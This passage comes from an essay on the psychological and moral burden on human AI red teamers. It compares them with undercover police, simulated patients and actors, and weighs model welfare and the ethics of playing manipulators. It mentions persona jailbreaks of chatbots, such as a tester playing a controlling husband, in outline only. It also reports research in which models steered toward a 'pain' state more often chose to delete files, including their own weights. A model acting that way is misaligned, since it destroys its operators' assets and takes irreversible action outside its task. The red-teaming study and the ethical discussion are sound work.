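Pogrebin and Poole (1993), in *Vice Isn't Nice*, interviewed 40 current and former undercover officers from 11 agencies around Denver, who had an average of four years in the role. Some found it a strain to play a criminal at work and be a conventional person at home, and a few could hardly resume their ordinary identity when off duty. Two said the work had left them feeling morally tainted. Two former undercover officers had trouble returning to regular duties because they missed their independence. The interviews had no fixed questions, so these counts are minimums, and others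 may have felt the same without mentioning it. Officers also spoke on their agencies' premises, sometimes in interrogation rooms, which probably made them less candid.

The review's text also attributes to this study, which used unstructured interviews with 40 people, a finding that 42% of officers had problems moving to another post. That figure comes from Honolulu, as the review's table correctly shows.

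In a 2020 study that Moretti and colleagues include, L. S. Curran interviewed five former officers in England, and not all of them had trouble with their identity. Three had feared discovery, and the two women had feared sexual assault. In Honolulu, 21% of officers often felt unreal while they were undercover, but only 3% did afterwards. Having to answer to a false name all day might well make an officer feel unreal.

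The more dramatic stories come from individual cases. Farkas describes Patrick Livingston, an FBI agent who spent two and a half years undercover investigating the pornography business. Less than two years after the investigation became public, police arrested him for shoplifting. He said he had been slipping into his undercover persona without needing to and without knowing why. He may have been telling the truth, but he was also facing disciplinary action, which gave him a strong reason to blame the persona.

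*Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) studied the same phenomenon under more controlled conditions. Its subjects were 48 Canadian federal officers on three-week training exercises, so it fell outside the review, which excluded simulations. Half the officers learned to play an active undercover role, and half learned to support them while only concealing who they were. One class used hypnosis to picture an alternative self, and the other used ordinary imagination exercises. The officers then reported whether their false identity had reappeared uncontrollably outside the exercises, and whether they had seen this happen to anyone else.

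It happened to some of them within three weeks, even though no real criminals were involved. This may be the most relevant result in the undercover research for red teamers, because the officers were pretending without being in danger. Officers were more likely to report it if they had changed their appearance or already tended to have dissociative experiences, such as losing track of where they are or feeling detached from themselves. Observers also saw more of it in officers who had used imagination exercises to picture their undercover selves.

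Officers in active roles did no worse than those in supporting roles, although Girodo and colleagues had expected them to have the most trouble. On this evidence, how vividly people imagine being someone else matters, not how much acting they do. Dana imagines the controlling husband in some detail but doesn't grow his beard or answer to his name. A tester who pastes in ready-made prompts imagines very little. The study measured whether the persona came back but not whether the officers minded. An actor who catches herself using a character's accent at breakfast, for example, might find it funny. The results also rely on officers' reports about themselves and one another, so some of the reappearances may have been trivial lapses.

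### Officers who pose as children online

Police who pretend to be someone else in online chats do work much closer to red teaming. *Investigators using the Internet to apprehend sex offenders* (Mitchell, Wolak and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with police about 544 American undercover cases that led to arrests in 2006. Officers had posed as minors in 76% of them.

For the master's thesis *Snagging the Online Sexual Predator*, Tetzlaff (2010) asked 17 such officers what the job was like. The 15 men and two women, aged 31 to 58, mostly played girls in their early teens. To be convincing, they misspelled words and kept up with teenage slang, and one unit subscribed to teen magazines. If a suspect wanted to talk on the phone, male officers got female colleagues to speak.

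None of the 17 officers had trouble separating the persona from themselves. One said he only had to look in the mirror. Another thought of the job as fishing, which ended when he made his catch and went home. Most could not do undercover work from home, and 14 said this made it easier to leave the job behind.

Three of the officers said the work had affected them badly. They talked more about the material they saw than the people they pretended to be. One father remembered abusive images while watching his child play, and another hesitated to bathe his daughter in case somebody misinterpreted it. A mother said she withdrew from her family because she was "constantly inundated with sexual content". All the officers handled images of child abuse as well as chatting, so the thesis can't separate the effects of the role-play from those of the images, but eight officers named the images as the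 worst part of the job. One coped by viewing each picture as a crime scene instead of a person.

The officers in these accounts played victims for years, some of them daily, and reported no blurring and no guilt about the deception. Since only blurring predicts much trouble for people who play blameless victims, this suggests that moral injury is the greater concern. It is also mildly reassuring for testers who pose as vulnerable teenagers.

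But everyone in the sample was still in the job and happy to be there, and ten had volunteered for it. Tetzlaff found them through colleagues' recommendations and a list of specialist units. An officer who had begun to confuse himself with a 13-year-old girl would probably have left the job or not have told a stranger over the telephone. Even in a random sample, a problem found in none of 17 people could still affect up to 16% of everyone in the work. Tetzlaff suspected that the officers needed more counselling than they thought, and only two worked for agencies that required it.

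The officers also steer the conversation less than a red teamer does. Under their rules, they may not contact a suspect first or be the first to bring up sex, because a court might then decide that they had enticed him into the crime. They have to wait for him to incriminate himself, whereas Dana must keep pushing until the chatbot gives in. A few officers did play darker roles. One estimated that he posed as an adult about 30% of the time, sometimes as a parent offering access to a child, and said it was easier but "more aggravating". Nobody seems to have asked him how it felt to speak as that parent, which is what matters most for Dana.

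### Danger, secrecy and the false self

Red teaming lacks the worst parts of undercover work, such as the danger that a target will find out who you are and come to your house. In the Honolulu survey, 26% of officers had believed that their lives were in extreme danger. Those who felt more endangered also had more nervous tension (a correlation of 0.42), slept worse (0.41) and felt more unreal (0.36). Without that danger, some of these symptoms should disappear too. Suspicion, the most common symptom in the survey, would be surprising in a red teamer.

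Red teamers also don't form the relationships that undercover officers do. Officers befriend people they later help send to prison, and some have to fake love. Social Science Space discusses a British officer who, under the name "Lizzie James", pretended for months to be sexually interested in a suspect. She later received compensation for trauma. Like Facebook's payment to its moderators, this is weak evidence about cause, but feigning desire for a man she believed was a murderer could plausibly have harmed her. The husband character Dana plays is only trying to get something from a program. The AI-box game, which lasts an evening, is the only exercise that puts a red teamer in a position at all like that officer's.

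The findings on secrecy apply better to red teamers, who often can't discuss what they find outside the company. In Honolulu, not being able to talk was the strongest predictor of symptoms. Decades later, moderators who had told fewer people about their work were also worse off. But an undercover officer may have nobody to talk to, while a red teamer in an office can usually talk to a colleague. Contractors who work alone at home under a confidentiality agreement are closer to the officers, so they would be the first people to ask about loneliness.

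Red teamers and undercover officers both play other people, but red teamers change roles far more often. An officer in Honolulu kept one identity for about a year, while Dana plays the husband in the morning and a swindler in the afternoon. Frequent changes may stop any one character from taking hold, or they may wear a tester out by requiring a new set of excuses every few hours. Research on undercover officers can't settle this, because hardly any of them have had to play a dozen people in a week.

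## Deception researchers, simulated patients and actors

Some people play false parts at work without the danger or isolation of undercover policing. In many psychology experiments, for example, a confederate (a member of the research team playing a part) deceives a participant. An ethics board normally approves the deception beforehand, and researchers normally tell the participant the truth at the end. If undercover officers suffer only because of danger and isolation, confederates should not suffer.

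Almost nobody has studied how deceiving participants affects confederates, the people who help researchers do it. The debate over deception in psychology has mostly been about the participants. The psychologist Herbert Kelman warned in 1967 that participants would grow more and more distrustful, which would make each new study harder to run and to justify. In 1985 Diana Baumrind, also a psychologist, argued that deception harms participants, the profession and society. Adam Oliansky's *A Confederate's Perspective on Deception*, published in Ethics and Behavior in 1991, is a rare exception, but a single article can't show how many confederates feel guilty, or for how long.

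In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, one staff member played the scientist who told participants to keep giving shocks, and another played the stranger who supposedly received them. The "scientist" stayed in the room while participants sweated, trembled and stuttered. Milgram later surveyed the participants about how they felt. No comparable survey of his staff seems to exist, though they would have been good people to ask about the effects of deceiving others.

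The closest thing to data comes from Festinger and Carlsmith, who paid students to tell a trivial lie to a woman they did not know. Three students told her the truth or wanted to explain themselves later, so the lie bothered a few people enough for them to act on it. Most of the students went along with it, and the interviewer asked them afterwards whether they had enjoyed the tasks, not whether they felt guilty.

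Companies also deceive their own staff, for instance by sending fake phishing emails to see who clicks. These tests can damage trust. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy tested employees with an email promising a holiday bonus, and it later apologised. Evidence about how the testers feel is much harder to find, beyond the impressions of the LessWrong reader who had run similar exercises. Any guilt might also come from having made a colleague look foolish, which doesn't happen when the target is a chatbot.

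### Simulated patients

Medical schools train simulated patients to act out an illness so that students can practise on them or take an exam. The students know it is an act, so simulated patients have no reason to feel guilty about deceiving them, and the characters they play have usually done nothing wrong. Moral injury is therefore unlikely to explain any distress the work causes them.

Conrad, an actor who works for the University of Toronto's programme, told Healthy Debate (2019) that he had done the job for 25 years and preferred it to film work. He found manic patients hard to play, especially for long periods. He once played someone with meningitis 32 times in a day.

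*Performance-related stress symptoms in simulated patients* (van Dalen, Rethans and Bokken, 2004) surveyed everyone who had worked as a simulated patient at Maastricht University in the Netherlands over the course of a year. Of the 84% who replied, 73% had experienced stress symptoms, with an average of four each. Even if everyone who didn't reply was free of symptoms, the rate would still be 61%. But the symptoms were mild, averaging 2.2 on a five-point scale. They were also not significantly associated with burnout scores, which is weak evidence that they were not just a sign of being worn out by the job.

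The same three researchers then held focus groups with 35 simulated patients at the university for *The impact of simulation on people who act as simulated patients* (Bokken, Van Dalen and Rethans, 2006). Most participants described negative effects, though these were short-lived. People still enjoyed the work, so an employer who asked only whether staff liked the job would have missed these effects.

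### Symptoms that match the part

If self and role can blur, a performer's symptoms should resemble the character's. In *When simulation becomes physical*, Rybak, Decavele and colleagues (2025) asked simulated patients at three medical exams in Paris whether they had developed new physical symptoms that matched the illness they had played, such as stomach pain after playing someone with an abdominal problem.

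On the day of the exam, 26 of 224 people (12%) reported such symptoms, with a median intensity of 30 out of 100. Over the following week, 22 of 200 people (11%) did, with a median intensity of 45 or 50 (the paper gives both figures). Among the 180 who answered both times, 37 (about one in five) had symptoms at least once. Only three people saw a doctor.

Only five of the 180 reported symptoms both times, so most of those with symptoms during the week had reported none on the day. This could be a delayed reaction, like Tagliabue's, or a coincidence, since many people get a stomach ache in any given week. Rybak and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the same questions without playing a part.

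The questions may also have produced some of the match between roles and symptoms. Each person answered two questions written for their own role and an open question about any other symptoms related to it. Someone who had played a heart patient would have been asked about chest pain but not about stomach pain. It would be fairer to ask everyone about every symptom, then check whether people who had played heart patients had more chest pain than people who had played other roles.

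The 20% figure may not apply to other groups either. Most participants were young women studying or working in health care, and 35% scored above a cut-off for health anxiety. Participants who worried more about their health were more likely to report symptoms. The rate also varied between exams. The odds of symptoms were less than a tenth as high in June 2024 as in June 2023, and Rybak and colleagues do not explain why.

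About a fifth of participants did not want to come back the following year, mainly because the work was a compulsory part of their studies. People with symptoms were no more likely than others to want to stop. This is another reason for red-team managers not to measure harm by resignations.

### How long the effects last

Few studies have followed simulated patients for more than a week, and those that did were small. The most reassuring study followed 11 girls aged 13 to 15 who played teenagers with a medical condition and a habit of taking risks. Medical students interviewed them in 111 sessions of over an hour each, over 6 to 14 months. Blake, Gusella and colleagues (2006), in *The risks and benefits of being a young female adolescent standardised patient*, found no significant change in the girls' behaviour problems or view of themselves, and no difference from six girls who had not taken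 part. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

The girls' one complaint was about giving the students feedback while still in character, and they unanimously asked to come out of character first. Red teamers make a similar switch whenever they stop playing a part to judge an output.

Playing a suicidal teenager had clearer effects. Hanson, Niec and colleagues (2007), in *Effects Associated with Adolescent Standardized Patient Simulation of Depression and Suicidal Ideation*, studied 24 adolescents who played either a suicidal patient or one with an ordinary childhood illness. Three scored in the clinical range for depression or suicidal thoughts, and none of the three got worse. However, those in the suicidal role behaved in ways that suggested a negative reaction, and two said they had been briefly depressed.

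The study of teenagers who played suicidal patients is closer to Clark's role-play as troubled teenagers than anything in the research on police officers. Playing a suicidal patient wrongs nobody, so a low mood afterwards fits blurring between self and role better than it fits guilt. But an hour spent thinking about suicide might lower a teenager's mood even without any acting, and the study had no comparison group that only read the script. The low mood also seems to have passed quickly.

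The longest follow-up found a lasting effect, though it may not have been harmful. In *Effect of emotionally complex roles on HIV-related simulated patients*, Triviño, Ferrer and colleagues (2013) questioned ten people straight after they had played patients in scenarios about HIV, and again a year later. They conclude that the roles changed how participants saw their own health and risk in the long term. A person who takes fewer risks after playing someone with HIV has arguably benefited. Similarly, a red teamer who becomes warier of charming strangers after playing a swindler is not necessarily worse off.

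### Actors who couldn't drop the character

In Bogotá, eight professional actors played victims of sexual violence and LGBTI patients in 18 sessions to train health workers. Six of them later discussed the experience in a focus group. Aguiar-Martínez, Díaz-Amado and colleagues (2023) report in *Vivencias del paciente estandarizado en población LGBTI y víctimas de violencia sexual* that the actors felt sad, angry, powerless and tired, and that these feelings carried over into daily life. One went home and cried on three Saturdays. Another had a panic attack during a consultation and said that his own identity disappeared into the character's.

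Most of the six actors said that within a few minutes they forgot they were in a simulation. By contrast, none of the officers who posed as children online had trouble separating the persona from themselves. The actors were face to face with a doctor and had trained to make the part as authentic as possible, whereas the officers mostly typed. Unlike the actors, the officers were also choosing to stay in a specialist job they liked, so the difference may partly reflect who was available to interview.

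The health workers' responses hurt as well. After hearing one patient's story, a doctor said she had expected something more serious. The actor took this personally and wondered whether doctors saw lesbians that way. Some actors were LGBTI themselves, so an insult to the character could also insult them. A tester who poses as a vulnerable person may have the same experience with a chatbot, as the Korean students did when they got chatbots to insult people like themselves.

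Psychologists call this kind of trouble in actors post-dramatic stress, a term Pendse and colleagues credit to Seton. They describe actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. They also cite professional actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas, took on parts of their characters' identities against their will, or re-enacted a role during an episode of psychosis.

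These case reports show that such things happen but not how often, because nobody counted the actors who played the same parts without ill effects. The cases of psychosis are especially hard to interpret. Some actors will become psychotic whatever parts they play, and their delusions may well draw on roles they know by heart. A role could therefore shape an actor's delusions without having caused the psychosis.

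The actors in Pendse and colleagues' first example were simulated patients, the group surveyed in Paris and Maastricht. Those surveys make the case reports more believable, but they also suggest that severe reactions are unusual. There are no such surveys to check the stories about stage and film actors, who may play one character for months.

### Whether training protects people

Actors tend to think their training protects them. For *Experiences of Simulated Patients Involved in Difficult Conversations*, Wiechula, Chur-Hansen and Davies (2024) interviewed 12 simulated patients in Adelaide, 11 of them trained actors. The actors said training had taught them to use their emotions in a scene and then separate themselves from the character. One said that hobby actors booked for eight hours sometimes could not continue after four. The one participant without acting training avoided emotionally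 demanding roles.

By contrast, *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment* (2023) used clinicians instead of professional actors, because the team thought actors had difficulty leaving disturbed characters behind. The researchers noted no negative consequences from 294 simulations, and the clinicians could withdraw at any time.

Neither result shows that the training made the difference. The people interviewed in Adelaide had a median of 14 years in the work, so anyone who found it unbearable had probably already left. The clinicians were not compared with actors in the same roles. Even if both groups are right about themselves, most red teamers have neither group's training, and a company can't assume that a good programmer knows how to leave the role of a convincing abuser after work.

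### Which parts cause trouble

When the work upsets simulated patients, they often blame emotionally complex roles, many performances in a row and too little time between them. Bokken and colleagues' focus groups named all three, but their earlier survey at the same university had found no significant link between symptoms and any factor it examined. Either the survey was too crude to detect the links, or the simulated patients were wrong about what had upset them.

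Emotional intensity is the most plausible of the three, because Hanson and colleagues saw a reaction to a suicidal role and Conrad singled out mania. Testers who play people in crisis come closest to these roles. The evidence is less useful for Dana's role as the controlling husband, because simulated patients mostly play people who need help. An abuser's part can be just as intense, but it involves different emotions, and nobody has measured how long they last.

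The effect of repetition is harder to judge. The actors in Bogotá thought that repeated performances made it harder to drop the character, but Rybak and colleagues did not record how often people performed. They suggest doubling the number of repetitions for some people to see whether stress rises. In Adelaide, an actor had played a palliative-care patient for years when one day, a colleague said, "it just hit differently", and he thought he could never do it again. A red teamer who tries the same persona on every new version of a model is in a similar position, and years without a problem would not guarantee that none will occur.

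Recovery time may be the biggest difference between simulated patient work and red teaming. The Adelaide centre's 74 simulated patients worked 10,399 hours in 2022, or about 2.7 hours each per week. The nine red teamers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed worked a median of 15 hours per week. The girls in Blake and colleagues' study performed one to three times a month, and the people in Paris worked at an exam lasting a day. The finding that effects fade quickly therefore comes mostly from people who had plenty of time to recover, and it may not apply to a contractor who starts another persona as soon as the last report is finished.

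People may also keep going when they should stop. One of the Adelaide actors felt very uncomfortable in a scene and thought they should probably have used the agreed safe word, but carried on because everyone was learning so much. A tester who is close to breaking a model has a similar reason to continue.

A role's similarity to the player's own life is the risk factor with the best numerical support. In Paris, simulated patients who had personally experienced something like the illness they played had about three times the odds of matching symptoms (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 7.07). Roughly one in three had them, compared with one in six of the others. The acting may not be the cause, because someone who has had back trouble is more likely to get back pain in any week, whether or not they play a patient with a bad back.

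Other studies have mostly had similar findings. *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory*, a 2025 study, found that people felt tired and agitated after scenarios that were difficult or based on personal experience. One participant in Adelaide had worked for a company that provided no proper character, and so drew on something too personal. Red teamers with a vague brief also have to invent a character, and the easiest source is their own lives. However, the review *Children & Adolescents as simulated patients in health professional education* includes a study in which 12 adolescents found roles close to their own experience easier to play. Both findings could be true, since remembering how an experience felt may make a role both easier to play and more distressing.

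Rybak and colleagues suggest choosing people with no personal history of the condition, but simulated patients may object to that. Last, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Engaging and supporting standardized patients involved in equity-seeking healthcare training*, interviewed 15 people in Canada and the United States who had worked on scenarios about race, gender, disability and similar subjects. The interviewees wanted to know what a role involved and to be able to refuse it, but they regarded being excluded because of their past as paternalistic.

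Red teams have another reason not to exclude such people. Pendse and colleagues quote a tester at DEFCON in 2023 who said that "you get more interesting results" by drawing on your own experience. A woman who has escaped a controlling husband would probably write Dana's messages better than Dana does, but the messages may also hurt her more than anyone else.

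## Moral questions raised by practising manipulation

Surveys of distress can't show whether playing a manipulator is morally acceptable, because a tester can feel awful about something blameless or fine about something wrong. But settling the moral question could affect a tester's health. People can suffer moral injury because they believe they have done wrong, and a sound argument might help someone whose belief is mistaken.

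### Whether anyone can wrong a chatbot

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests count for its own sake, as a dog's do. If a language model isn't a moral patient, then Dana doesn't wrong it by flattering it or lying to it while playing the controlling husband.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, takes this view in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), writing that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that consciousness is very likely biological because it helps living things stay alive. Anthropic is less sure. Its constitution, a document on which it trains its Claude models, states that the company does not know whether Claude is a moral patient. Suleyman objects that this makes what Claude says about itself worthless as evidence, because a model trained on such a document will express uncertainty about itself. He is right about that, but his objection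 removes only one reason to think that models have feelings and doesn't show that they have none.

Some researchers examine models' internal activity instead of relying on what models say about themselves. *The Pain Axis* (2026), whose lead author shares a name with the red teamer Valen Tagliabue, found a pattern of internal activity in 25 models that distinguishes pain from other unpleasant states. According to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, the pattern responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, models wrote about being worthless and more often chose to delete files, including their own weights. The pattern also appears in models without assistant training, so Suleyman's objection about testimony doesn't explain it.

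Language models may distinguish descriptions of pain simply because people often write about pain, and any system that learns from their writing will learn which words go with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaging numerical representations of words also separates descriptions of pain from similar sentences, though language models do better on some of the tests. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models do not report pain states that researchers inject into them. The models may feel nothing, or they may be unable to describe what is going on inside them, so a tester can't find out whether a model feels pain by asking it.

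So there is some reason for caution, but not much. How much also depends on the test. Threatening a model with deletion is harm aimed at the model, whereas Dana's husband is friendly and thanks it for listening. But SmarterArticles quotes Anthropic's report of "apparent distress" in an earlier Claude model when users sought harmful content, which would cover Dana's request, however polite. Many safety tests also deceive the model about its situation, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that this would be ethically fraught if models had interests.

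In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (October 2026), Anthropic announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models. Its *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in the same list as bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. Anthropic exempts "model testing and research", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. But it separately forbids people to jailbreak its models without prior authorisation, so an independent tester could qualify for the cruelty exemption and still break the jailbreaking rule.

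Anthropic's published exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop pointless abuse, but less sense as a complete answer to the possibility of suffering, because an experience can hurt just as much when it is useful to science. Scientists who experiment on animals have to justify the number of animals they use and limit the animals' pain, and the exemption has no equivalent requirements.

Some AI researchers have set limits for themselves. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the team considered dropping the unpleasant parts of its experiment, but went ahead because the results might protect future AI systems. In pilot tests, mild criticism had no more effect than neutral text, while extreme language could make the model stop engaging, so the team looked for a level in between. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) recommends using threats against models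 only as much, and for as long, as the result requires. A red team would lose very little by following this advice, since it doesn't need to send forty abusive messages if ten are enough to show a flaw.

Davies (2026) argues in *sticks and stones and chatbots* that anyone who sells something that words might hurt is responsible for first trying to build it so that words don't hurt it. If he is right, a tester who is upset by inflicting abuse has a complaint against the company as well as a moral question about their own conduct.

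Suleyman would reject most of this. His greater fear is that a model trained to think it has rights will be impossible to control, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reports that he would oppose comparable measures at Microsoft. But his argument is about what developers should teach models, and a tester can stop after ten messages without teaching the model anything.

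### When the target is a person

People can certainly be wronged, so tests on humans need a much better justification. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game agrees to be manipulated, as a poker player agrees to be bluffed, but the poker player knows roughly what sort of bluff to expect. Someone who agrees to two hours of persuasion has not obviously agreed to have the other player exploit a recent bereavement, even if the rules allow it.

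Using a model to do the manipulating, as Google DeepMind did, does not change what researchers morally owe participants: they must still get participants' consent and explain the deception afterwards.

### Whether practice makes people worse

Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals but should not be cruel to them. In his lectures on ethics, he argued that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work damages his own humanity, though he does not wrong the dog. Kant also thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder on humans. His argument does not depend on what the victim feels, so it is easy to apply to machines.

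Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, extends Kant's argument that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other to robots in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012). In *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can show a person's vice even if it never leads to cruelty to people. Simon Coghlan and colleagues ask in *Could Social Robots Make Us Kinder or Crueller to Humans and Animals?* (2019) whether cruelty to robots does lead to cruelty to others.

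Kant thought that scientists who experimented on live animals acted cruelly but could be excused by their praiseworthy aim, whereas cruelty for sport had no excuse. Anthropic draws a similar line between research and needless abuse. But Kant also believed that England kept butchers and surgeons off juries because they were too used to death. Surgeons have an excellent purpose, so a good aim might justify the work without protecting the worker from becoming hardened.

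Plato raises a worry in the *Republic* that fits role-play even better. He wants the guardians of his ideal city to avoid playing base people, because imitation that starts young can become habit. On this view, speaking as the husband is dangerous for Dana, whatever happens to the chatbot.

Actors can fairly reply that someone who plays Iago is not betraying Othello and wants the audience to see how the betrayal works. Similarly, Dana plays the husband so that real husbands like him will fail. If vice depends on attitude, Dana's attitude is the opposite of the character's.

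This reply is less convincing when the tester enjoys the cruelty. Enjoying the puzzle is harmless, but testers may find it hard to tell which of the two they are enjoying. One rough check is whether the tester carries on after getting everything needed for their report.

Some kinds of pretending seem wrong even to people who don't object to an actor playing Iago. In *The Gamer's Dilemma* (2009), the philosopher Morgan Luck points out that most players accept murder in video games but not child abuse, although neither has a real victim. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies the difference. A tester who has to write as a child abuser may therefore feel tainted even if they accept that acting is generally harmless.

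### Evidence from violent games

If Kant is right, people who practise cruelty on things without feelings should become crueller to people. Nobody has tested this in red teamers, but psychologists have tested something like it in hundreds of studies of violent video games.

In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined studies with more than 130,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson's *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015) combined 101 studies and found only 0.06. If game-playing and aggression both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means that 56% of the heavier players are more aggressive than the typical person, compared with 44% of the lighter players. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures are 52% and 48%.

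Part of the gap comes from unpublished research. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed Anderson's data in 2017 and found signs that experiments with weak results had gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the short-term effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments was very small. The correlations from surveys held up better, but surveys can't rule out that aggressive people like violent games.

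Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful here, and the two sides' estimates from them are close. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) pooled 24 such studies and put the effect of violent games on aggression at about 0.08, after adjusting for earlier aggression and other differences. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples and got 0.06. Prescott and colleagues conclude that violent games make young people more physically aggressive, while Drummond and colleagues think imperfect methods could produce an effect this small.

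Even the higher estimate gives little support to the idea that pretend violence makes ordinary people violent. But red teaming differs from games in ways that could make the effect on testers larger. Dana invents arguments for an abuser rather than pressing buttons, and people who argue for a position do tend to move slightly towards it. The studies also measured things like fights and blasts of loud noise, which wouldn't reveal the worrying change in Dana's case, a new readiness to flatter, pressure or mislead people at home.

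Research on undercover officers adds little here. The disciplinary records in Honolulu and the interviews with officers who posed as children online were mildly reassuring, but neither study measured whether officers lied more in private life. With so little evidence, Kant's prediction justifies asking testers' partners and friends what they have noticed, but not banning the work.

### Whether a good purpose leaves something to regret

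In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer describes a politician who believes torture is always wrong but orders the police to torture a rebel leader who knows where bombs are about to explode in apartment buildings across a city. Walzer argues that giving the order may be the right thing to do, but that the politician is still guilty of a moral wrong. He thinks a good person in that position would feel guilty, and he would distrust a politician who didn't.

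Other philosophers think this is confused. Kai Nielsen replied in 1996 that a politician who chooses the least bad option has done nothing wrong, though they may well feel terrible. If Nielsen is right, a manager should reassure a distressed tester that they did the right thing. If Walzer is right, reassurance alone would be slightly dishonest, and the manager should also admit that the company asked for something bad.

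But Walzer's politician has a man tortured, whereas Dana asks a chatbot for a plan. If the model has no interests and nobody uses the plan, Dana has done no wrong to feel guilty about. Dana may feel something closer to what Bernard Williams called agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels worse than any bystander would, because he was the one driving. We would think less of him if he felt nothing, even though he isn't to blame. Likewise, it could be true that Dana did nothing wrong, and hearing so could still be little comfort.

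Undercover police provide a more practical model, since they sometimes launder money or trade in stolen goods with official permission. The law professor Elizabeth Joh calls this "authorized criminality" in *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009). Officers do it to give suspects a chance to commit a crime, or to protect their own cover. Dana's request similarly gives the chatbot a chance to misbehave, and the charming husband is Dana's cover.

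Gillespie and colleagues cite Joh on the psychological risks of undercover police work, but her main concern is accountability. Police forces largely decide for themselves, in secret, which crimes their officers may commit, and outsiders can rarely check those decisions. AI companies are in much the same position when they approve tests of their own products.

Some red teaming could be a crime. In many countries it is illegal to generate sexual images of children, even to test whether a model will do it. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers run such tests.

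### Applying the conditions to Dana

Britain's Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 lets officials authorise an undercover officer or informant to commit a crime only if they believe this is necessary and proportionate. They must also consider whether a lawful method would work. Necessity, proportionality and authorisation are a good test for red teaming too.

Suppose the manager wants 50 more plans like the one the chatbot gave Dana.

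The first plan was probably *necessary*, because the company didn't know that the chatbot would help and couldn't have found out by guessing. The next 50 need a separate justification. A few might show whether the flaw depends on the husband's charm, and Dana will have to try again after engineers attempt a fix. But software could rewrite Dana's successful messages in dozens of ways, and if it finds the same flaws, nobody needs to spend a week playing the husband.

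To judge *proportion*, the manager has to compare what the company would learn with the harm the test would do. A chatbot that coaches abusers could harm a great many women, so the possible benefit of testing is large. But most of that benefit comes from the first few plans, while every further session strains Dana about as much as the last. The manager also has to consider the women whose accounts Dana read that morning. They wrote to help one another, and nobody asked them whether their accounts could be used to play an abuser. Dana could probably use a summary by someone who works with abused women instead, which would be kinder to the women and perhaps to Dana. The model's possible interests also count, though only a little in a friendly conversation.

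*Authorisation* requires the developer's permission, which Dana has. It should also require approval from someone who doesn't need the 50 plans to meet a target, because a manager with a deadline is badly placed to judge whether they are necessary. A company can authorise Dana to play the husband, but it can't decide for Dana whether doing so is compatible with Dana's conscience.

If the manager settles for five more plans, a summary instead of the forum posts, and a colleague's approval, the test seems justified. Dana might still owe the women something, even if only to treat their posts with care. A test on a live person would leave much more to put right, even if it met every condition. The tester would owe that person the truth, and probably an apology.

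### Who ends up doing it

Dirty hands raise a further problem when one person gives the order and another carries it out. Unlike Walzer's politician, who sought power and has it, a contractor who plays an abuser for an hourly wage has no power and didn't seek any, while the company and the public benefit from a safer chatbot.

Even if contractors agree to the work and would be worse off without it, the arrangement can still be unfair. Someone with rent due may agree to play a rapist because refusing would mean losing the job, so their agreement is poor evidence that they find the work acceptable. Agreement is better evidence when people can turn down one topic and keep the rest of their work. Gillespie and colleagues point out that companies increasingly pass this work to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections and little job security. The people least free to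 refuse may therefore get the worst tasks.

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for American research on humans, objected to choosing subjects because they were easy to find or easy to manipulate. It noted that poor patients on hospital wards had once borne the burdens of research while private patients got much of the benefit. Red teamers aren't legally research subjects, but the same objection applies to choosing them for those reasons.

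The choice is harder when the best tester is also the person most likely to suffer, such as someone who has lived with racism or an abusive partner. Leaving these testers out may leave people like them less safe. But taking part means asking a machine to abuse them, as the Korean students did, to help fix a problem they did not create. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to elaborate on their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. They also ask whether companies rely unfairly on employees from minorities.

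Paying these testers more would be fair, but higher pay makes it harder for a poor person to refuse. Giving them a say in what to test and what counts as a fix seems better, because it treats them as experts rather than bait. The only Muslim employee on a team should also be free to test for arithmetic mistakes like everybody else.

Confidentiality agreements add to the burden, though companies have a real reason for them. A tester who published Dana's four messages before engineers had fixed the flaw would be helping abusers. This justifies keeping the messages and the flaw secret, but not how the work made Dana feel, how many hours it took or whether Dana could say no. An agreement that forbids testers to discuss these things mostly protects the company from criticism, and it leaves testers alone with any guilt.

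Secrecy can also hide whether the work did any good. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find get fixed. This matters morally because Dana justifies spending a morning playing an abusive husband by saying it will help to stop men like him, and that justification fails if nobody reads the report.

An unfixed finding isn't always a betrayal. The company may delay a release because of it, learn that the flaw is rarer than it looked, or have no fix that wouldn't also block women asking for help. If the company is merely careless, Dana isn't to blame, since a person can act well on a reasonable expectation that turns out to be false. That expectation is no longer reasonable after the tenth ignored report, but a contractor who never hears what happened to the earlier ones can't know that.

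## Whether the strain biases what red teams find

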